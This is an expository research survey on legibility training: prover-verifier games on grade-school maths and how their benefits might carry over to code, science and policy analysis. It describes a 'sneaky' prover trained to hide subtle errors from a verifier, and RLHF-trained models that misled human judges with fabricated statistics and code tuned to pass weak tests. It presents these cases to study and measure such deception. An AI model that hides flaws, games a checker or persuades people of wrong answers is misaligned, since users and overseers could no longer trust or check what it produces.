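# Testing legibility training across domains of decreasing verifiability

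## Legibility training on mathematics with known answers

In research on language models, legibility is how well a judge weaker than the author can tell from a text whether it is correct. The judge may be a smaller model or a person with little time, and the text may be anything from a sum to a policy memo. Legibility matters because language models increasingly write things that the people relying on them could not have written, and people who cannot check an answer have to take it on trust.

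Legibility training means training a model to produce outputs that are correct and that a weaker judge can check. The best-known demonstration used mathematics problems with known final answers. A program can mark these answers, but not the reasoning behind them. Most of what people would like to check has no answer key, so the question is whether a model that learns to write checkable solutions where answers are known also writes more checkable proofs, code, scientific arguments and policy analyses.

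A direct way to find out whether legibility training carries over to other domains would be to test the mathematics-trained model, with no further training, on formal proofs, natural-language proofs, code with partial tests, scientific argument and policy analysis, in that order. In each domain, it is harder to establish whether an output is correct than in the one before. No published study appears to have run the whole series, but researchers have done the mathematical training, and how they did it affects what could carry over.

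### Completeness and soundness

The question comes from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a strong language model, the prover, write solutions to grade-school word problems and a much weaker model, the verifier, score each solution for correctness. They then trained the two against each other.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, had already set up such a pairing with small neural networks. They took the idea from complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are to solve and to check. In that theory, an interactive proof is an exchange between an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power and a trusted verifier with limited computing power. In one demonstration, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue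 plus sign, and the prover always argued that it did. Through training, the prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot in the image, and the verifier learned to check that spot. The prover could therefore establish its claim if, and only if, the image contained a blue plus sign.

Two properties define success in such a game, and Kirchner and colleagues adapt both to written solutions. *Completeness* holds when, for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. *Soundness* holds when no prover from the same family of models can write an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts. A verifier could do its part for completeness by accepting everything, or achieve soundness by rejecting everything, so the difficulty is in meeting both conditions at once. No neural network will meet the definitions exactly, so in practice the researchers looked for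 a prover that is usually right, a verifier that accepts most of its correct solutions, and few false acceptances when other provers make a limited effort to fool that verifier.

Anil and colleagues compared eight arrangements of the game and found that the outcome depends heavily on who moves first. If the prover commits to a strategy first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in the prover's messages. The prover gains only when the verifier answers yes, so its best strategy is to send messages that contain no information, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone". If the verifier must commit to a rule first, before seeing the particular problem, the prover can do no better than supply what the rule requires, and the best rule is one that only real evidence satisfies. They prove that reaching equilibrium in this verifier-first game is equivalent to finding a complete and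 sound protocol.

Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem for written solutions. It assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which is not true of any actual language model, and nothing guarantees that training will reach the equilibrium. The theorem is a reason to set up the game this way, but only an experiment can show whether the game yields solutions that are easier to check.

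### How the training proceeds

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic examples from ChatGPT and split the enlarged set in half, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. Each problem has one known answer. A program checks a solution's final answer against it, and the result is the *reference label*. The judge does not see this label, and the researchers use it to score the judge. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out is labelled "correct".

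Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had already received light training on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. In the main run, pretraining the prover took about a thousand times as much computing power as pretraining the verifier. The training consists of rounds with two phases each.

The verifier trains first. It receives solutions, half correct and half incorrect, and learns to score the correct ones above the incorrect ones for the same problem. In the first round, the solutions come from the initial prover, and their errors are natural. In later rounds, some come from the provers of earlier rounds, so the training data includes solutions that previously fooled the verifier.

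Then the researchers hold the verifier fixed and train the prover against its scores by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts and training makes attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. The prompt assigns the prover a *helpful* or *sneaky* role with equal probability. In both roles, the prover is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky prompt tells the prover to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to point it out. The same network is used for both roles. After each round, the researchers reset both models to their initial weights and change only the mixture of solutions used to train the verifier.

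The reward that worked best compares each solution with others to the same problem. The prover writes a batch of solutions, the verifier scores them, and subtracting the batch average from the score of a solution *z* gives its relative score *V′(z)*. The reward is then

$$
R(z)=\begin{cases}
+V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0 \text{ and } z \text{ fits the role}\\
-V'(z) & \text{if } V'(z)>0 \text{ and } z \text{ does not fit the role}\\
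-1 & \text{if } V'(z)\le 0
\end{cases}
$$

where a solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is incorrect. Suppose, with invented figures, that four solutions in the helpful role have relative scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and that only the first is wrong. The first earns −2 and the second earns 1. The last two earn −1 each, although they are correct.

Under this reward, a correct solution that scores below average gets the same reward as a wrong one with the same score. This departs from the theorem, which requires every solution that fits its role to get a higher reward than every solution that does not. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of fitting the role, and found that this helped training converge. They also tried a stricter reward that put fitting the role first, but it trained worse. They attribute this to the helpful and sneaky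 solutions quickly drifting into different styles. A very small model could tell the two roles apart throughout that training, probably from surface features, and a verifier that can spot the sneaky style does not need to check the arithmetic. With the preferred reward, the styles also diverged in the first round, but by the last round the small model did little better than guessing. This is some evidence that the later verifiers had to attend to the content of a solution.

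The verifiers became harder to fool, which the researchers tested by training fresh provers in the sneaky role alone. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, none of these provers found an exploit within 8,000 training steps against verifiers from after the initial round. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute stayed exploitable until round 4. The method also seems to need a verifier that is smaller than the prover, but not too much smaller. Training became unstable and the solutions turned into babble when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller. When the two were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers suspect that these failures were not just due to poor tuning, but they could not rule that out.

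### What people could check in 45 seconds

Everything so far concerns legibility to a small model. To test legibility to people, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to mark solutions true or false. The contractors had 45 seconds for each solution and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or a search engine. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each version of the prover, assigned at random, and worked for at most four hours. They received no feedback on whether their verdicts were right. The researchers dropped four contractors whose performance they could not distinguish from chance, and collected 15,983 judgements.

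Legibility training is naturally compared with correctness-only training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards only the right final answer. Correctness-only training made the prover very accurate on these problems, but its solutions became very strange. They grew longer as the model began solving each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended with the correct answer. The contractors had reliably told right from wrong in the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate on these. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that they made nearly twice as many errors. The decline was greatest on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to be able to check the solution.

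Over successive rounds of legibility training, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and in less time. By the last round, the solutions were as legible as the starting model's, though not clearly more so, and far more of them were correct. The training is better described as preserving legibility while raising the solutions' accuracy than as creating legibility, which makes sense because the starting model had learned from derivations written by people. Whether legibility improved at all therefore depends on which model is used for comparison.

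Two features of the test affect how far its results can be trusted. First, the researchers left out every problem for which a prover had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, around a third of the problems in each round. This was sensible, since only the remaining problems supply both kinds of solution, but it means the findings don't cover the easiest and hardest problems. Second, the contractors had to judge whether the whole solution was valid, whereas the experiment counted a solution as correct if its final answer matched the known one. A careful contractor who rejected a right answer because of a bad step would presumably have been marked wrong. This can't happen very often on grade-school arithmetic, but it could be more common where arguments are longer and answers are easier to guess.

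The researchers also ran an earlier pilot, which they call "potentially flawed". Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could be mistaken for an effect of training. The main result, on the helpful prover, does not depend on the pilot, but three other findings do. The first is that people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. Fatigue alone would produce the same decline, so this claim, also one of the paper's headline results, has much weaker support than the one about helpful solutions. The second is that people judged solutions no more accurately when the prover trained on the verifier's score alone, with no roles and no check on correctness. The third concerns the readability of solutions from training with a full-sized verifier.

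### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct. The term adapts the idea of a performance tax, which Leike (2022) defined in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* as the drop in a model's performance on some capability relative to a version without alignment training. He argued that such taxes matter because customers in a competitive market move to whichever product performs better.

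OpenAI reports that legibility training improved accuracy half as much as correctness-only training. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as roughly 60% and 80%, respectively. That is a large gap on problems meant for children, but legibility may not require losing that much accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues point out that their prover had to work out the problem and present the solution in the same text, and that a model free to think untidily before writing a clean version might lose less. They add that one could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more readable, though they knew of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The reward may also contribute to the loss, since it gives no extra credit for a correct solution that the verifier scores below average.

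Some evidence suggests that the tension persists in newer models. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial reasoning traces from 12 openly available reasoning models and recorded how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. Traces from more accurate models tended to help less, though the correlation was modest (−0.39) and Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the more accurate models, produced the most helpful traces. The study did not give any of the 12 models legibility training, so it doesn't show whether such training would reduce the tension.

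Kim and Lee tried to remove the tax by splitting the work between two models. A *solver* trains for correctness alone, and a *translator* rewrites the solver's rough solution in a form that the verifier can check, keeping the solver's answer. A faithful translator replaces the helpful prover, and a sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, but the game is otherwise much the same. Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. In the 2024 version, a prover that gets any problem wrong is incomplete, whereas here the verifier only has to accept the solutions that are correct. This seems an improvement, because a model can get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the others, and the older definition doesn't separate correctness from checkability.

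The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, and the verifier from the smaller Qwen2-1.5B. All of them trained on an enlarged version of the same grade-school problems. On 1,024 test problems the accuracies were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained for correctness alone | 57.0% |
| Translator, working from the solver's solutions | 56.9% |
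| Rerun of the original prover-verifier method | 22.3% |

The legibility tax nearly disappears when the translator is compared with the solver. This is largely expected, because the translator receives the solver's answer and is penalized for changing it. On the test problems, it kept the answer 99.8% of the time. The comparison doesn't show whether the translator's solutions are easier to check, and Kim and Lee ran no test with people. They report that the solutions became shorter and better structured over the rounds, and they print samples.

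One of the samples gives reason for caution. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total over two days if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. The faithful translator's solution after eight rounds states yesterday's figure as 42, works out today's as 126, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. Kim and Lee present this as a solution that gets straight to the point, and a reader can easily supply the sum. But the sneaky translator's solution goes through the same two steps and gives the answer as 126. The two solutions differ in substance only in their last line, so a reader has to do the missing addition to know which is right. A single example proves little about the method as a whole, but this one shows that a short, tidy solution may leave the decisive step to the reader, and why a test with independent judges is hard to do without.

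The 22.3% is well above the starting model's 9.6%, so the original method did teach the model something, but this figure also needs care because the rerun differs from the original in several ways. Kim and Lee used different and much smaller models, and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, verifier loss and prompts. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, because training was too slow otherwise, and stopped at round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. They say that a main cause of the legibility tax, besides the coupling of correctness with checkability, could have been that the prover had no room to reason before writing its solution. The solver-translator pair has that room by design, but the rerun does not. A fairer comparison would let the original prover reason privately first, which they list as future work.

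### What the 2024 experiment did not test

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised to find that training against a small model made solutions more legible to people. Legibility transferred from one kind of judge to another, but the problems stayed the same. They used a single dataset, which they describe as relatively easy, with quite standardised solutions, and they state that they did not study generalisation to other domains.

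They also say that the method requires answers that someone can certify during training and solutions that can be justified in words. Recognising a face is their example of a task that fails the second requirement, because people do it easily but can hardly explain how. They call the method fully general as long as there is a finite set of final answers to label, and propose applying it next to harder mathematics, code and human preference data. Where labels are too hard or expensive to collect, they suggest one might hope that legibility carries over from domains that have them.

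They expect that training on a *diverse set* of domains could lead to good generalisation from domains with labels to those without. They make no such forecast for a model trained on mathematics alone, which is the case the ladder would test, and any evidence that such a model would generalise has to come from other studies.

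## Measuring whether an output has become easier to check

Comparing legibility training's effects on arithmetic and policy analysis requires a measure that means the same thing in both domains. Roytburg and colleagues note that some studies define "legibility" by whether a weak verifier can catch bad answers, some by whether a person can follow the text, and some by whether the text is meaningful to another model.

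Legibility is used here in the narrow sense of a weaker judge's ability to tell whether an output is correct, so it depends on the judge's knowledge, time and tools as well as on the text. It has to be measured over many outputs, including incorrect ones, because a judge who accepts a correct solution may accept everything.

### What legibility is not

A wrong answer can be perfectly legible, although legibility is easy to confuse with correctness. In one problem used by Kirchner and colleagues, Bart burns five logs a day from November to February, and the task is to find how many trees he must cut down. A solution from late in the training counts only 11 days in November. Any adult can see the error, so the solution is legible to people, but it was not legible to the small verifier, which gave it a high score.

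Fluency can make errors harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions about a text and argue for their answers. In one argument from before RLHF, the model first defended one answer and then the other, and the judges noticed. After RLHF, it argued consistently for the same wrong answer, which made the argument better written but its error harder to notice.

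Brevity is no better as a guide. Roytburg and colleagues give the example of reasoning that consists only of the statement that the answer is 5. It is short and has no repetition or backtracking, but it gives the reader nothing to check. Length doesn't guarantee legibility either, since training for correctness alone produced long, unreadable solutions.

Persuasiveness is the hardest property to separate from legibility, because both make judges more likely to accept a correct output. When an output is incorrect, persuasive writing makes judges more likely to accept it, while legible writing helps them reject it. In another of Wen and colleagues' examples, a model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated statistics, and a judge cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

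A text is faithful if it reports the reasoning the model actually used. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question and says so is faithful, but its reader has no way to check the answer. A model might also guess a theorem and then write a valid proof that played no part in the guess, which would make the proof legible but unfaithful. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility from explainability. A legible solution can be verified however the model reached it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that for most practical purposes one need not establish that a model's reasoning is faithful, and that it is more useful to ask what an observer can identify from it.

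### Why raw accuracy misleads

The obvious measure is raw accuracy, the share of judges' verdicts that match the reference labels. Its weakness is that it also depends on how often the model is right. In this invented example, a model is trained and judges mark its outputs before and after:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 50% | 80% |
| Correct outputs that judges accept | 80% | 90% |
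| Incorrect outputs that judges accept | 40% | 70% |
| Raw accuracy | 70% | 78% |
| Balanced accuracy | 70% | 60% |

Raw accuracy weights the judges' success on correct and incorrect outputs by how common each kind is. After training it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. *Balanced accuracy* gives the two kinds equal weight:

$$
\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of correct outputs accepted}+\text{share of incorrect outputs rejected}}{2}
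$$

After training, this measure is (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60%. A judge who accepts everything or tosses a coin scores 50%.

The outputs have become more persuasive and less legible, although the judges' raw accuracy has gone up. After training, someone who accepted every output without reading it would have a raw accuracy of 80%, which is higher than the judges achieved by reading the outputs.

The outputs that judges accept are more reliable for users after training, with 84% correct, compared with 67% before. But almost all of this improvement comes from the model being right more often. The judge's reading now adds much less. A judge's acceptance raised the chance that an output was correct from 50% to 67% before training, but only from 80% to 84% after.

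Balanced accuracy can fall because judges become more lenient, even if they can still tell better outputs from worse ones. Signal detection theory provides a check, assuming that each output gives the judge an impression of its quality, that these impressions are normally distributed with equal spread for correct and incorrect outputs, and that the judge accepts anything above some threshold. Under these assumptions, the acceptance rates in the table imply that the means of the two distributions are 1.09 standard deviations apart before training and 0.76 after. The judges have therefore become less able to tell the outputs apart, as well as more lenient. Asking judges how confident they are, rather than only for a yes or no, would allow the same check with fewer assumptions.

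### When approval rises without correctness

Wen and colleagues found much the same pattern with real judges. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and a language model then learns to score well with it. In the question-answering task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five judges with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests.

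For question answering, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. For programming, they had noticed that the students tended to write a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, while the judges did considerably worse:

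| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Incorrect outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first case, the student judges did worse than a coin toss. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. The incorrect programs had become harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. One passed four such tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

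Wen and colleagues presented this as something ordinary RLHF can do by accident. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found good reasons to doubt that the training was ordinary. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer, so the language model usually couldn't learn to be right. The reward models did not see the passages, so they couldn't distinguish true arguments from merely plausible ones.

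Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The cuts therefore explain much of why accuracy had not improved before, though perhaps not all of the misleading behaviour.

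The original team told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the reward models' information by design, because real evaluators often can't read everything. The original paper had not mentioned this, and it makes the setup look less like standard practice. The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the study with human judges, retrain with the task-specific reward or repeat the programming experiment. They found that the code for the programming experiment cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code.

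The critique weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, and the size of the effect in normal training is unknown. The human measurements still show that people can approve of a model's outputs more while judging their correctness less accurately. The critique also suggests a risk for legibility training in domains like policy analysis, where the prover can score well by being plausible if the verifier lacks the information to tell whether an output is correct.

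Two later studies point the same way, but neither measures legibility. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to over 80%, but misleading language also became more common. On political questions, for example, the use of weasel words rose by about 9.8%. *RLHS* (2025) reports a study of 200 people in simulated shopping scenarios. Their satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback started marginally higher than with a model trained on simulated hindsight, then fell significantly. A satisfaction rating is not a judgment of whether an output is correct, so these results support the general worry about approval more than any claim about judges' accuracy.

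### Natural and planted errors

Balanced accuracy corrects for the number of errors but not for how subtle they are. If training removes a model's obvious mistakes, the errors that remain will be harder to catch, and judges may do worse even if the writing is just as clear. Wen and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing false acceptances only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. This keeps the questions the same, though the errors can still differ.

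Another approach is to plant errors. The experimenter makes a step in an output wrong and carries the consequences through to the conclusion. Judges then see some outputs with planted errors and some without. The method supplies incorrect outputs even when the model rarely makes mistakes, and the experimenter knows where each planted error is.

Roytburg and colleagues used a larger model to do this to reasoning traces. They kept only altered traces whose length was within 15% of the original, whose answer had changed coherently, and which did not give the game away with words such as "error" or "incorrect". They also collected natural failures, from problems that most of the 12 reasoning models got wrong. A small model, Phi-3-Mini, then tried to identify the wrong traces. The scores below are for mathematics and combine the share of flagged traces that were wrong with the share of wrong traces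 that were flagged (1 is perfect):

| Author of the traces | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.83 | 0.47 |

Natural errors were harder to catch than planted ones for all three models, but by very different amounts, and the top two models swapped ranks. This is partly because the natural errors came from harder problems. Still, testing with only planted errors would make GPT-OSS-120B look much more legible than it is when it makes its own mistakes.

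Wen and colleagues found a similar gap with a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on the errors of their own RLHF-trained model. Planted errors are best used for matched comparisons, with natural errors reported separately to show whether the result holds for mistakes that models make on their own.

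### Why three models are needed

Testing whether judges do better with the legibility-trained model than with the starting model in each domain can miss the benefit of legibility training. The training may be useful mainly for preventing the damage that correctness-only training does, as on the grade-school problems.

Correctness-only training may not do the same damage in other domains as it did on grade-school problems. Wen and colleagues also trained their models on true correctness and had people judge a smaller sample of outputs. False acceptances rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. In question answering, the explanations were generally unconvincing and judges often chose "unsure", while in programming the judges became more confident and better calibrated. These models were tested in the domains they were trained in, so the results don't show how training on mathematics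 would affect code.

Some invented balanced accuracies for policy analysis show what each comparison can miss:

| What happened | Starting model | Correctness-only model | Legibility-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage, so nothing to repair | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Damage that legibility training did not prevent | 62% | 54% | 54% |
| Damage that legibility training prevented | 62% | 54% | 62% |

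Measuring the effect of legibility training requires comparing the legibility-trained model with both the starting model and a model trained only for correctness. If it scores the same as the starting model, legibility training may have prevented damage, or there may have been none to prevent. If it scores the same as the correctness-only model, there may have been no damage, or legibility training may have failed to prevent it. So if correctness-only training never made policy analysis harder to judge, a zero difference between the two trained models in that domain is not evidence that the benefit failed to transfer. If legibility training improved on the starting model, to 68% for example, that would be evidence of transfer even without any damage.

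The correctness-only model and the legibility-trained model should start from the same weights and train on the same mathematics problems. The experimenter should choose which version of the correctness-only model to use before seeing any judgements, because comparing against an unreadable version from late in training could exaggerate the benefit of legibility training.

### Gain and retention

The series of test domains is a *ladder*, and each domain is a *rung*. The *gain* at a rung is judges' balanced accuracy on the legibility-trained model's outputs minus their balanced accuracy on the outputs of a stated comparison model. The most useful comparison is usually with the correctness-only model, with the comparison to the starting model reported alongside it.

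A gain is hard to interpret alone, because there may be more room for improvement at some rungs than at others. *Retention* therefore divides the gain from training on mathematics by the gain from legibility training in the domain itself. Let $B_k(M)$ be the judges' balanced accuracy on model $M$'s outputs at rung $k$. Let $L$ be the model with legibility training on mathematics, $L_k$ the model with legibility training at rung $k$, and $C$ the correctness-only model. Then

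$$
\text{gain}_k=B_k(L)-B_k(C),\qquad
\text{retention}_k=\frac{B_k(L)-B_k(C)}{B_k(L_k)-B_k(C)}
$$

The same comparison model appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so a retention of 100% means that training on mathematics helped judges as much as training in the domain did.

Gain and retention can move in opposite directions. Suppose balanced accuracy on code is 60% for $C$, 68% for $L$ and 76% for $L_k$, and on scientific argument it is 55%, 58% and 59%. The gain falls from 8 points on code to 3 on scientific argument, but retention rises from 50% to 75%. The retention figures suggest that legibility training of any kind does little to help judges of scientific argument, and that training on mathematics provides most of the available benefit. Someone who looked only at the gain would conclude that the benefit of mathematical training fades between code and science.

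Retention is unreliable when the in-domain gain is small. If that gain is one point, a half-point change in the numerator moves retention by 50 percentage points, and if it is zero, retention is undefined. Training in the domain also requires reference labels, which are scarcest on the lowest rungs. For policy analysis it may be impossible to train $L_k$ well, and a poorly trained $L_k$ would make retention look too high. In that case it is better to report only the numerator and leave open how much of the possible benefit it represents.

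### Who should do the judging

Time-limited people are the closest match to the people legibility training is supposed to help, but their results depend heavily on the conditions. A 45-second limit suits grade-school arithmetic but is far too short for a policy analysis. The measured gain will be close to zero if the limit is so short that everyone guesses, or so long that everyone finds the errors. A pilot with the starting model's outputs could set a suitable limit for each rung, and that limit should then stay the same for all three models.

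The results also depend on who the judges are. Wen and colleagues hired 45 judges for question answering and kept 35, dropping those with very low accuracy, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. This makes the data cleaner, but it also removes the people whom a persuasive text would probably mislead most. Even the remaining judges could disagree, and the correlation between different people's verdicts on programs was only 0.63. Several people should therefore judge each output, and results from contractors or students don't necessarily show what specialists could do.

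Small models are cheaper and can judge thousands of outputs without fatigue. They work best when they can check each step from the text alone. Roytburg and colleagues' small judges did worse on graduate-level science questions than on mathematics, which the researchers attribute to checks that need facts the judges lacked. If a small model finds no gain on scientific arguments, the reason might therefore be only that it lacks the scientific knowledge to check them.

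Small models and people do not always find the same things easy to check, as Bart's 11-day November shows. The judge should at least be a different model from the verifier used in training, because the prover may have learned that verifier's weaknesses. Having both people and small models judge a sample of outputs at each rung would show where small models can stand in for people.

A third option is to ask a strong language model to rate how readable the outputs are. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rating for the reasoning that models write before they answer. The rating model scores each text from 0 to 4 for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer). Legibility here does not require correctness or good reasoning,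 so a confused argument can get full marks for legibility if a reader can follow it.

Emmons and colleagues tested the legibility and coverage ratings by damaging good texts. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and removing important steps lowered the coverage score. Undamaged reasoning from five models scored 97–100% for legibility and 95–99% for coverage, which leaves little room to detect an improvement.

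More importantly, they rated reasoning only when the final answer was correct. This makes sense for their purpose, since it keeps a model's ability on the task out of the score. But a measure that excludes incorrect outputs can't show whether readers would catch them, and a fluent argument with invented statistics might well score high on both legibility and coverage. Readability ratings can replace a human check for gibberish or missing steps, but not judges who have to decide whether an output is correct.

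## Ordering domains by how well their answers can be checked

The proposed order runs from formal proofs, the most verifiable, through natural-language proofs, code with partial tests and scientific argument to policy analysis. This treats verifiability as a single quantity, but it combines how reliably, cheaply and quickly someone can establish whether an output is correct, and a domain can rank high on one of these and low on another. Software tests can be cheap to run but miss most errors, and a panel of experts can be reliable but take months. If the domains have no single order, a finding that the benefit of legibility training "fades after code" has no clear meaning.

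### Components of verifiability

An output can only be correct if something settles what counts as correct. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives two reasons why a task's input may not settle it. It may lack information that someone could supply, such as the codebase a program has to fit into, or the answer may depend on taste or culture and have no fixed value. If $R^*$ is the share of uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves, the rest splits into a resolvable part and a subjective part:

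$$
1-R^*=\delta_r+\delta_u
$$

Formal proofs and fully specified code have neither a resolvable gap nor a subjective one. Code with an ambiguous specification has only a resolvable gap, which clarification would close. Open-ended advice has a subjective gap, which no amount of information can close. A policy analysis can contain all three cases, since it may include arithmetic on a budget, a forecast that needs more data, and a judgement about whose interests matter most.

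Even for code, there is often no fact about whether a solution is correct. SWE-bench is a collection of programming tasks taken from real software projects. *SpecGuard* (2026) classifies 349 of these tasks with a disputed test, and in 15% of them the disputed test checks behaviour that the task description does not determine. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing test tasks, offers a rough check for this problem. Two experts read the task and each write a procedure for marking solutions. If the task is well specified, any solution that passes one procedure should also pass the other.

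When a question has a correct answer, the next component is the error rate of the best available check. For a formal proof, the check is a proof checker, a program that confirms that each step follows by fixed rules. In most other domains it is an expert, and experts make mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) describes a way to measure how often they do. PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports without knowing that some were test items with known answers. The researchers made some of these items by introducing factual errors into real sentences. The same method would work in any domain where an experimenter can plant an error.

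A check can also get worse when models train against it. *The Verification Horizon*, which concerns rewards for coding models, rates checks on robustness as well as scalability and faithfulness, because training widens the gap between what a check rewards and what people want. This is mainly a problem for the models that get legibility training in each domain, since the mathematics-trained model never trains against the checks used in the other domains.

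Agreement among independent experts is a separate component because experts can agree and be wrong, or disagree about a question with a definite answer. In some domains, expert opinion is the best check available, so agreement is the only part of reliability that anyone can measure, and the error rate is unknown.

The cost of checking an answer is also easy to confuse with the delay before it can be checked. An expert may need hours to grade a long proof, but the verdict can be ready the same day, whereas a forecast takes almost no work to check but can't be checked until the outcome is known. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes feedback delay in its model of verification costs, so faster feedback expands what people can afford to verify. This makes sense in an economic model, but researchers who must finish an experiment within a year can hire more experts, while no amount of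 money will show them the effects of a ten-year policy in time.

Direct checks can also be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that the most informative feedback is sometimes the least safe to obtain. Testing a drug on patients reveals more than testing it in a petri dish, but the patients may die. Testing economic and public health policies raises the same problem. This ordering counts danger as part of the difficulty of checking.

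The last component is coverage, meaning how much of the output the check examines. A check can be accurate about what it examines and still miss most of what could be wrong. The answer key for the grade-school problems, for example, covers only a solution's last line. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from genetics, where a model proposes a stretch of DNA that could code for a protein. The proposal can meet several conditions that are easy to check and still have a flaw that is found only by scanning the whole sequence.

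The components would affect a legibility experiment in different ways. Cost and delay mostly make it harder for the experimenter to get reference labels, and don't in themselves make a text harder for a judge to follow. A high error rate makes some of the labels wrong, which can make judges look less accurate than they are. Questions with no correct answer can't be given reference labels at all.

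### Wei's criteria

The best-known list of what makes a task easy to verify comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Under his "verifier's law", the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. He gives five criteria, which overlap with the components above:

| Wei's criterion | What it requires | Nearest component |
|---|---|---|
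| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what good solutions are | Fact of the matter, expert agreement |
| Fast to verify | Checking a solution takes a few seconds | Delay, cost |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions can go through the check at once | Cost |
| Low noise | The verdict follows the solution's quality closely | Error rate, coverage |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | None |

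Wei's list is about training, which explains most of the differences. A reward that ranks solutions helps a model learn, but being only valid or invalid doesn't make a proof less verifiable. Defining objective truth as agreement does little harm when choosing training tasks, but the ladder needs to keep the two separate because experts can disagree about a question that has a true answer. For example, economists may disagree about whether a past tax cut raised employment.

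Wei also observes that people can make a task more verifiable by preparing for it. An answer key lets anyone check an answer to a competition problem at a glance, and a good set of tests does the same for code. Other tasks are hard to prepare for in this way. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Because verifiability depends partly on what people have already built or learned, each rung has to be defined by the available check as well as the subject of the tasks.

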